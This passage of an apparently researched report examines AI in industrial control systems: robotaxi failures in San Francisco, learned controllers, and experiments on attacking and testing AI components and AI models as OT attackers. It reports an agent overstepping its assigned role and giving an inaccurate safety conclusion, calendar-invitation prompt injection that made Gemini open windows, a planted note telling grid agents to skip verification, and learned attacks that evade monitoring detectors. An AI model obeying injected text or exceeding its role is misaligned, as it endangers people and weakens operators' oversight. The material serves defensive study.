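Google's work led to trials in other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes tests of a learned controller, run with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The controller saved about 9% of energy at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These savings are smaller than the 30% Google reported, but they come from live A/B tests, which compare two methods of control directly.

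*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without confirmation from a public first-hand source. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict energy use and a system that then picks the best action, which would also fit an older method called predictive control. Eight years after Google's announcement, it is still unclear to outsiders which kind of algorithm ran the cooling.

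In manufacturing, Yokogawa has sold its learned controller as a service since February 2023. Sakura advised other companies to use AI only where conventional control still falls short, which in a well-automated plant would limit it to a small part of the plant. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 decision-makers at manufacturing companies, 42% expected AI to have a significant effect on plant autonomy within three years. The survey does not measure how many of them have since let AI control anything.

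Evidence from the energy industry is much vaguer. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that electric grids and other industries are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring language-model agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT security, so he probably hears about such projects early, but he also has a commercial interest in them. He names no operator, site or result. His account gives reason to believe that energy companies are trying this, but not enough detail to place any of them on the four-step scale. The learned controllers for voltage and congestion discussed earlier come from research papers rather than operators' records.

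Transport has the most visible examples of step 4. Waymo's driverless taxis steer, brake and accelerate without a person in the car, and they make tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. Remote staff answer queries that the driving software sends when its confidence is low. Amazon's Zoox has a permit for a pilot service in California. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling, the Zoox vehicle has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer because nobody is meant to drive it. This suggests that field staff could not use the most obvious manual fallback for a stranded car, which is to get in and drive it away.

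### Agents that write the control program

In the factory and the data centres, engineers built the control system and the AI chose values within it. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language-model agents build the control system as well. In this design, one agent works out which devices a task needs and calls on a separate agent for each device. Together the agents write and test a control program, prepare the computer that will run it, and install the program. When the task changes, they revise and retest the program.

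The language models do most of this work before the equipment moves. The finished program follows fixed rules, so a model's unpredictable reasoning does not decide each movement. If the program relies on AI for a task such as recognising objects, its rules specify how long it waits for an answer and what it does if the answer is late or invalid.

The researchers, who work at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, tried the design on a small sorting station with a conveyor belt, a robot arm, a camera and two sensors that detect passing objects. A person supplied a file with the sorting rules and the storage positions. The agents wrote a program that stopped the belt when an object reached the robot and had the robot put objects in three places in turn. The researchers then asked for sorting by colour or shape, and the agents added the camera and linked each object's image to its later arrival at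 the robot. Finally, the agents changed the program so that the robot picked up cubes and let everything else pass.

All three versions worked in the demonstrated trials. In the first version, when the program could find no free storage place, it also held the belt still until a person had fixed the problem. The evidence is logs, code and video from selected trials, with no success rate, so it shows that the approach is possible but gives little indication of how reliable it is.

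The mistakes that the agents made along the way are at least as informative:

- The lead agent wrote the robot's motion program itself, although its instructions gave that job to the robot's agent. It stopped only after a reminder.
- When messages from the sensors arrived corrupted, the lead agent suspected the communication settings. In fact its own program was reading only five bytes of a six-byte message. It found this after someone outside the system asked it to look at the bytes.
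- One report concluded that the program would not miss any sensor signals while it analysed an image, because it had already told the belt to stop. But a belt takes time to stop, and nobody had checked whether an object could pass a sensor during that time.

The last mistake would be serious at the pumping station. An agent might report that the tank cannot overflow because the program sends a stop command at 4.5 metres, but the tank could still overflow if the pump failed to stop.

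This kind of AI is hard to place on the four-step scale. An agent that writes the PLC's program also writes the upper limit that is supposed to block a stop level of 5.1 metres, so a single error could affect both the command and the check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues want the agents to work within permissions that people set, but the lead agent's first mistake shows that a written instruction does not enforce a permission.

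### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's taxis began to stop in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions, although no attacker was involved.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases the car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and it waits for the answer. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the following sequence:

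- **12:00.** The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope without notable problems.
- **15:00.** Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power.
- **17:00.** Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and cars wait longer for answers.
- **17:55.** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars.

The service resumed the next day except where the power was still off. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

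Such a precaution can fail suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars share 20 remote staff, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total (Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has per car). If each car normally needs help once every 40 minutes, the staff receive 20 requests a minute, which they can answer promptly. In a blackout, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, which would produce 80 requests a minute if all the cars kept moving. The queue grows until about 400 cars are driving and 400 are stopped, each for about ten minutes. If each car instead needed help after every 20 minutes of driving, the staff could almost keep up.

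Remote staff are therefore a good fallback when cars run into trouble independently, but a poor one when a single event affects the whole fleet. Similarly, stopping is usually the safest action for one car in trouble, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

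### How much harm the stoppages did

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 cars in the affected area between 12:00 and 23:00. The regulator defines these as stops in which the car could not proceed without outside help, but more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo noted that some of the stops happened away from dark traffic lights and resulted from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour.

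The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported instead that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. This can't be right if only 829 were in the area, and the authority probably mistook stops for cars. Its other figures agree better with Waymo's. It counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which is just under 4% of 1,593.

The average stop is a poor guide to the worst ones. SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Firefighters or other emergency staff had to move at least two cars.

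The power cut exposed weaknesses in three duties at once:

| Duty | What went wrong | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them | Waymo now gets an alert when requests surge, and can mark a blackout area so that cars ask less often |
| Communications | Cellular networks failed in places, and emergency services waited for Waymo to respond, once for almost an hour | Waymo has given hotline staff more training, and the state has set a time limit for answering |
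| Backup power | Some of Waymo's own facilities lost electricity | Waymo's filing lists no remedy |

The role of communications is the least certain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks failed, but Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention lost connections. If some cars could not reach the remote staff, more staff would not have helped them. Waymo has also not explained which facilities lost power or whether this slowed its response.

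### How the regulators responded

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless taxis may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Republic World (2025) reported that the commission told Reuters it was looking into the stoppages. In January, the commission sent Waymo written questions. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, asked the commission to work with the DMV to require emergency operations plans from robotaxi companies. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

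In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo to describe its procedures for protecting passengers during major disruptions. In August they approved the company's expansion into more of the state. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the December power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review, because the DMV is responsible for the safe operation of cars on public roads. The commission's proposed ruling in September covered permits, exemptions and airports, but had no section on mass stoppages.

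In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to The Robot Report. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. They address the first two duties in the table but, judging by these summaries, not backup power.

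### Later failures

The DMV's emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to see the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie attributed much of the disruption to Waymo and to gaps in state oversight. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency services "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If those reports are correct, the manual fallback itself malfunctioned, which is more serious than another traffic jam. The city's transport agency also contributed to the trouble that night and apologised for its failures.

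Some residents wanted to keep the cars away from large events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, accepted this as a possible short-term measure but not a permanent one, because people such as hospital staff still need to travel. His objection will grow stronger as more people depend on the service.

The failures on California's freeways in 2026 came from the cars' driving rather than from the support around it. Waymo cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway trips in all its markets,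 and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems. More remote staff or better backup power would not have prevented these incidents unless the cars had recognised that they needed help.

### What outsiders cannot see

We know this much about Waymo because its cars stop in public and a regulator can question the company. Even so, Waymo refused to disclose the number of stalled cars at a hearing on 9 January 2026, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. In March it still declined to tell city officials how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

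Learned controllers in factories and power stations attract much less attention. No public register of AI in industrial control loops appears to exist, so most of what is known comes from suppliers' announcements. Yokogawa's claim to a world first rested on a search of public sources, which would have missed any company that had done the same thing earlier without announcing it. Suppliers also have little reason to announce that a customer has switched a controller off.

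Lee warns that many operators collect too little data from their OT networks to determine whether an incident was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake, and that AI will make this harder. He also says an AI supplier could go out of business and its product could stop working overnight. If an operator had let its staff forget how to run the process by hand, it would then have an outage even without an attack or a faulty model.

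## Experiments on AI components inside control systems

Researchers can learn little from the records of working plants about how often AI fails there, so they provoke failures in laboratories and simulations. They can repeat an attack hundreds of times, which no water company would allow on a plant that supplies a town, and compare the results with normal runs.

### Detectors that miss small delays

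Machine-learning detectors can monitor control-network traffic and raise an alarm when it looks abnormal. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, tested five of them on a laboratory rig in which two reservoirs feed a mixing tank. The rig used industrial equipment, including a Siemens PLC and a Cisco firewall. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already reached the connection between the PLC and its valves and level meters, and could delay messages there but not change their contents. At the pumping station, a late stop command would let the water rise a little above 4.5 metres.

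A machine-learning program chose which messages to delay and when. It was trained on a simulation of the rig, where it was rewarded for disturbing the process and penalised for behaviour that a detector might notice. The table gives the results for a slow, cautious version of the attack.

| Attack | Share that the five detectors caught |
|---|---|
| Random delays, for comparison | 84–99% |
| Learned, attacker knows nothing about the detectors | 69–70% |
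| Learned, attacker knows the types of detector and has data from a similar process | 28–37% |
| Learned, attacker knows everything about the detectors | 0.1% or less |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks, because almost half of the alarms in those tests were false, compared with at most 18% in the tests with random delays. Staff will probably stop trusting alarms that are wrong so often. The last row is a worst case, since few attackers would have a full copy of the detector.

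The slow attack pushed the process about 3% away from its set points. A more aggressive version caused an error of 9%.

The learning explains only part of this, because the detectors were already poor at noticing small delays. When Pasikhani and colleagues added short random delays to a tenth of the messages, the detectors caught only 47% of these much simpler attacks. They caught 18% of the slow learned attacks, though another comparison in the same paper puts that rate at 6%, so the size of the learned attack's advantage is uncertain. The learned attacks also wore out the valves and pumps faster, increasing their movements by 7.9%, compared with 3.2% for the random delays.

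Retraining the detectors on examples of the attack helped somewhat. Against an attacker with partial knowledge, they caught 43–50% of slow attacks, though about 40% of alarms were still false. Against one with full knowledge, they caught 5–7%. The best combination of defences caught 52% across all the attacks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also found, in experiments on robots, that this kind of training protected learned controllers inconsistently.

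A PLC could instead apply a fixed limit to how long a valve may take to respond. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest this as an alarm that needs few resources, but give no results for it. They also left out detectors based on physical laws, such as a check that a tank's level agrees with its inflow. Their results therefore count against neural networks that monitor traffic, but not against automatic detection in general.

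### A planner tested on recorded water data

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. Researchers attack it and record its sensors, pumps and valves, and others can use the recordings without a plant of their own. One recording from July 2019 has 14,996 rows, roughly one per second, and covers three hours of normal operation and one hour of attacks.

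Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, used this recording to test a language model as an emergency planner. A separate model forecasts the level in one tank. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 millimetres, the language model proposes three ways to drain the tank. A program discards impossible proposals, subtracts the drained water from the forecast and picks the plan with the lowest predicted peak. In 15 trials, the researchers added a sudden rise, a gradual drift or noise to the recorded readings. These disturbances followed a fixed pattern, so an attacker would not need to know anything about the AI to produce them.

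The system prevented a forecast overflow in five trials. Two older forecasting networks in the same arrangement did so in four and two trials.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the tests used recorded data, which stays the same whether or not the planner opens a drain valve. The researchers therefore counted a success when the forecast minus the drained water fell below the threshold, so each system was judged by its own forecasts. The new system forecast eight overflows and brought five below the threshold, while the better of the older networks forecast only four and brought all of them below it. It would take a test on a real tank to tell which forecasts were right.

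Testing on a recording also misses implausible actions that a live valve would expose at once. The planner could specify a drain rate of up to 60 millimetres per time step. If a step is one row of the recording, the level would fall by 3.6 metres a minute, which is probably impossible in a small plant.

Another problem is that the drift and noise represented faulty sensors, so the tank may not have been too full in those trials. Two of the five successes came from these trials. On a live plant, the system might have thrown away water in response to a false reading.

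The experiment gives some support for checking a language model's proposals before acting on them. Gopali and colleagues report that the model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, but that the system never carried out these proposals. The system has a fixed rule that allows only draining, which would be enough to block them. The whole decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. That would hardly matter at the pumping station, where the tank takes half an hour to overflow, but it is too slow for many electrical faults.

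### Learned controllers and the limits around them

An attacker can also corrupt a learned controller by tampering with the chip it runs on. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes tests on a simple learned controller that keeps a table of scores for each action in each situation and picks the highest-scoring action. The researchers briefly disturbed a chip's voltage or clock so that it stored wrong numbers. An attacker would normally need physical access to do this, for example by opening a roadside cabinet, so the defence includes locking up the equipment.

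In a traffic simulation, one infinite score in a traffic-light controller's table increased vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold compared with normal operation. Less than 4% of the table was corrupt. An infinite score is higher than any finite one, so the controller probably kept repeating a bad choice.

The researchers then stored three copies of each value and used the value that at least two copies shared. This corrected every fault they injected but required extra storage and computation, and tampering could still halt the device. This works because a disturbance usually damages only one copy. It would do little against a network intruder who can write the same wrong number to all three.

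Corrupted training data can have equally crude effects. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a poisoned controller for electric-vehicle charging requested 500 kilowatts regardless of the available capacity, exceeding the limit in every test. A simple method for removing the bad data's influence stopped this but introduced another fault. The model's figures for power, voltage and current were inconsistent with each other in 66% of tests, compared with 25% for a model that had never been poisoned. Operators should therefore test a repaired model as thoroughly as a new one.

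A safety layer that enforces fixed limits can hide how much a model depends on it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned drone controller with a safety layer that corrects any command that would take the drone through a ceiling. With the layer on, the drone stayed below the ceiling in all 1,000 test runs. When the researchers switched the layer off after training, the drone crossed the ceiling in every run. The model had learned to perform well with the layer's corrections but not to avoid the ceiling by itself.

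At the chemical plant in Yokkaichi, a learned controller has run for four years behind limits and interlocks. Its record is evidence that the controller is safe with those limits in place, but does not show that it would be safe if somebody relaxed them to save more steam or bypassed them during maintenance.

### Text that operates equipment

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that prompt injection can control physical devices. They sent their own account calendar invitations containing instructions for Google's Gemini assistant. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the instructions and, in separate demonstrations, turned off the lights, started a boiler and opened windows in a flat. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no password or inside knowledge of the model.

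The researchers rated the open window as more serious than the boiler because a burglar could climb in. It is the most interesting case for the convergence of digital and physical security because a calendar entry defeated a physical security measure. The demonstrations show that such an attack can work in a commercial product, but not how often it would succeed. A flat also has far fewer protections than a factory, where the assistant should not be able to reach the equipment.

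The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google then added filters for malicious instructions, handled web links more strictly and asked users more often to confirm sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such defences would reduce the risks from mostly high or critical to medium at most. They based this estimate on their judgement, using a rating scale, rather than on repeating the attacks.

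*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used five copies of a language model to play the staff of a nuclear control room in a text simulation. Attackers sent them up to ten messages per session, either posing as regulators, managers or suppliers, or working through a compromised assistant. The attackers could not see the team's instructions, but they received a short summary of what each message had caused. An attack counted as successful if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions during the session. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so no second model had to judge whether a conversation sounded harmful.

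The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with a lost safety function. The models had different weaknesses. Fifty sessions defeated at least one of them, but none defeated all four. A panel of these four models that acts only when all agree would therefore have stopped every recorded attack. The experiment did not measure how many legitimate actions such a panel would block, or how long it would take to agree.

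Some defences worked for one model and not for another. In one set of tests, researchers began with ten protective rules, including a two-person check for important actions, then added another copy of the same model as a safety adviser. This cut the attackers' success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, and in the logs, the adviser approved requests from impostors. With 72 sessions in each group, the drop for GPT-5.4 mini is far too large to be luck, but the rise for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 24 sessions to 31, could well be. An operator still cannot assume that a safeguard tested with one model will work with its replacement.

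Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken. Lee and colleagues also note that their simulator tests how a team responds to pressure and does not reproduce reactor physics.

### Checking commands against physics

An operator can check what a command would do to the equipment instead of trying to recognise malicious text. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built such a check for a simulated grid with 14 substations. Before releasing a command, the software calculates the resulting power flows, and it blocks any command that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid.

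Rafy used a random generator instead of a real language model. It proposed dangerous commands about 84% of the time, as if an attacker had taken over an agent. In 500 trials, 421 dangerous commands would have gone through with no check, and 210 with a filter that looked for suspicious text. The physics check stopped all 421, blocked no safe commands and nearly always took less than half a millisecond.

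The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the same calculation was used to label commands as dangerous and to choose which ones to block. In a more realistic test, where the lines could carry 20% less power than the software assumed, the check accepted 30% of the dangerous commands.

A deliberate attacker can do more damage than a wrong rating. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulates a local grid with 26 solar installations, some of which the operator has told to limit their output. An agent asks to let them produce more, and a physics check blocks the request if the voltage would rise more than 5% above nominal. The attacker controls the data the installations report and knows the operator's model of the grid, but cannot alter customers' electricity meters. As in the false-data attacks on state estimation, the attacker chooses readings that agree with each other.

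The check wrongly approved 3% of unsafe requests without an attack and 95% with the false data. The agent and the check had both relied on the same corrupted grid data, so their agreement didn't show that a request was safe. Xia compared several remedies.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Physics check alone | 95% | 3% |
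| With a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| With a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| With new readings from the solar installations | 82% | 18% |
| With four independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

In the trial step, the operator allows a quarter or half of the increase and checks whether the voltage responds as expected. Querying the solar installations again achieves little because the attacker repeats the false answer. The independent meters work because the attacker does not control them, just as the float switch protects the tank because it does not depend on the stuck sensor.

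The rejection rates in the table are higher than an operator would normally see, because Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit. With the independent meters, most wrongly rejected requests were very near the limit, and the rate of wrong rejections fell to about 1% at the far end of the tested range. The calculation took 0.2 milliseconds, but on a real grid, waiting for four meters to reply would take much longer.

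The protection is also weaker against attacks designed for this check, and 20% of unsafe requests got through when Xia tried them. Clerical errors also let unsafe requests through. When the records listed an installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the improved check approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the simpler one.

### Whether the agents check for themselves

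Xia then gave the decision to three Claude models. The false data mostly did not fool them, though Xia had expected it to. The models could read the independent meters and usually did so without being told to. None of the 174 unsafe requests in these tests led to an excessive voltage, whereas a simple program that relied on the grid model carried out every one.

The models behaved slightly differently when a planted note, which appeared to come from the company that manages the solar installations, said that no verification was necessary. They then approved three of 87 unsafe requests, and an independent check outside their control blocked all three.

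The models were very cautious and protected the grid partly by wasting electricity. They released only 68–76% of the solar power that was safe to release, compared with 96% for the simple program behind the independent check.

In another test, Xia offered the check to two of the models as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from errors in the check itself. But for a simple program that never used the tool, compulsory checking reduced violations from 72 to none. Making the check compulsory therefore matters most for agents that would otherwise skip it, and an operator may not know in advance which agents those are.

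Requests that fail the check go to a person, so false rejections create work for control-room staff. If an operator received 50 safe requests a day close to the limit, a 22% rejection rate would send 11 of them to staff. None of these experiments measured how well people handle that work. In the nuclear simulation, fixed rules replaced the person who approves important actions, and Google's confirmation requests depend on users reading them before agreeing. Waymo's experience in San Francisco shows that even sensible requests for human confirmation can fail when too many arrive at once.

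### From the laboratory to a working plant

The experiments start after the attacker has gained access. A result of 95% means that the attack usually works once someone controls the solar data. It doesn't measure how likely someone is to gain that control. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI security research often assumes transparent models and controlled tests, whereas operators have old equipment, suppliers' models they cannot inspect, and processes they cannot stop for testing.

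Most of the tests also measured outcomes short of an accident, such as a wrong mixture, a long queue of cars or a voltage slightly above its limit. Whether people would be hurt depends on safety systems that the experiments left out. At the pumping station, if the aggressive delay attack raised the stop level of 4.5 metres by 9%, to about 4.9 metres, the float switch at 4.8 metres would cut the power first. The slow attack would raise the stop level by 3%, to about 4.64 metres, and the switch would never act. The town would be in no danger, but the pump might wear out early without anyone knowing why. Safety systems are therefore likely to stop the most aggressive of these attacks but miss the subtle ones, which are also the hardest to detect.

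That assumes the switch works, but at Taum Sauk and Buncefield the last line of protection was in place and disabled. A laboratory with new, carefully installed equipment will not reproduce such neglect. Laboratories also leave out experienced staff, who may notice an odd sound from a pump or a batch that fails a quality test. To find out how these protections work together, researchers would need to repeat the attacks on a physical testbed with its safety system connected and real control-room staff on shift, and count how often each intervened.

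## Tests of AI models as attackers of industrial networks

An attacker who wants to overflow the tank at the pumping station has to break into the operator's network, find a way from the office computers to the PLC, and work out which commands would do harm despite the float switch. Few people can do all three, because office computers and industrial equipment require different knowledge, and this expertise barrier has given OT some protection. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much of the missing knowledge AI models can supply. Together, their tests cover most stages of an attack, but none follows one from the first break-in to lasting damage at a working plant.

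### Getting through the office network

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published results from several. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

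AISI built another range, Cooling Tower, around OT. The Decoder describes its target as control technology of the kind used in power plants and factories. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

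Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, although on a real network each failure might alert somebody.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes it as the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range does not simulate an energy company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had gone through a security design review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

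OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The models ran without their safeguards against hacking, which an ordinary customer would first have to get around.

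| Range | Industrial equipment | Defenders | Access at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | None | Already inside the network | 6 of 10 attempts, spring 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial controls | None | Already inside the network | 3 of 10 attempts, spring 2026 |
| Zero Energy | None described | None active, but stronger security controls | More than AISI intended, because of a setup error | Every completed run, December 2026 |

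AISI's posts do not describe the simulated machinery in Cooling Tower or what the model had to do to it. The three successes are therefore evidence that a model can finish an exercise designed around OT, but they are little help in estimating the damage such a model could do.

The ranges were also easier because they had no defenders, so a model faced no consequences for actions that would normally set off an alert. This is a serious limitation if the target is a large bank, but it may matter less for a small water company, since many infrastructure operators collect too little data from their OT networks to notice an intruder.

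The models improved quickly during 2026. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests from June, found that the leading models could make progress through networks like those of real companies but were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed possible ways in, struggled with long operations and left warning signs when the network had defences. Six months later, the Zero Energy results made the finding about reliability out of date, at least for undefended networks. The Zero Energy tests did not check the finding about warning signs, because nobody was watching for them.

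Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement between the two generations of OpenAI models that AISI compared. The average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in another set, which used real software and hardware. These tests were not specific to OT.

### Making sense of industrial data

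Once inside an industrial network, an attacker has to understand unfamiliar control equipment and the messages it exchanges. The security company Dragos runs an annual contest that tests some of this knowledge. In October 2025, more than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 challenges, which included examining recorded control-network traffic, event logs and malicious programs.

One entrant was CAI, an AI agent made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a paper by its developers, reports that CAI solved 32 challenges and came sixth. The table compares CAI's points with the winning human team's, before deductions for using hints.

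| Hours into the contest | CAI | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI started slowly because many of the short opening challenges needed human help. It then reached 10,000 points before anyone else, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team, and led the contest between hours 7 and 8. It had 15,100 points by hour 10 but gained only 3,800 more in the next 14 hours.

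This slowdown is hard to interpret because it was partly the developers' choice. They paused some of CAI's work after hour 10 and stopped it altogether at hour 24, as they had planned. The difficulty of the remaining challenges may also have contributed. CAI never solved two of them. One was a program worth 1,000 points that only the top three teams analysed, and those teams did not solve the other one either.

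CAI also reached its ranking with help from people, who fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave it small hints. It used every hint the organisers offered. Even so, a model that keeps pace with the best human teams on such challenges could save a less skilled attacker a great deal of study. It could help defenders just as much, since most of the challenges involved investigating an attack rather than carrying one out. None of the listed categories required a contestant to run or damage a physical process.

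### Planning an attack

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a study of ten AI models that planned attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The researchers gave the models information about potential targets and asked them to assemble the steps needed to reach a given objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates for complete plans:

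- Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts.
- Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%.
- The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2%.
- The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, so luck cannot explain the gap between 32% and 90%. The categories are confusing because "frontier" usually refers to the most capable models, yet the models in that group did worse than one that anyone can download. Sabin does not explain how Frenos sorted the models, and Frenos withheld their names. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three strongest models are newer than the others or better at this kind of task for some other reason.

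Sabin's account also leaves unclear what counted as a successful plan. The study scored plans, not their effects on equipment. A plan to overflow the tank might look complete but fail because the float switch stops the pump. The models started with information about their targets that a real attacker would have to collect. Frenos sells security products and benefits if the results alarm operators.

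The study may understate what the strongest models can do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that the models could have produced better plans with better tools around them.

### Moving equipment

The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models act on physical equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models achieved every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and changed their approach when blocked. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Control-room staff at the pumping station, who need 20 minutes to notice that the tank is too full, would not yet have seen anything wrong.

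Booz Allen sells security services, so its interest in the result is much the same as Frenos's. But the models had to move real equipment, which is harder to fake than a plausible written plan. Being able to move equipment does not mean that a model could damage it.

Researchers at Forescout, another security company, ran a narrower test. They used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack on one model of WAGO PLC to work on another. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the PLC unusable.

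That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted secret, lasting control of the PLC, but a town that depends on the pump would still have an outage until field staff switched to manual control or fitted a spare.

### Does expertise still protect OT?

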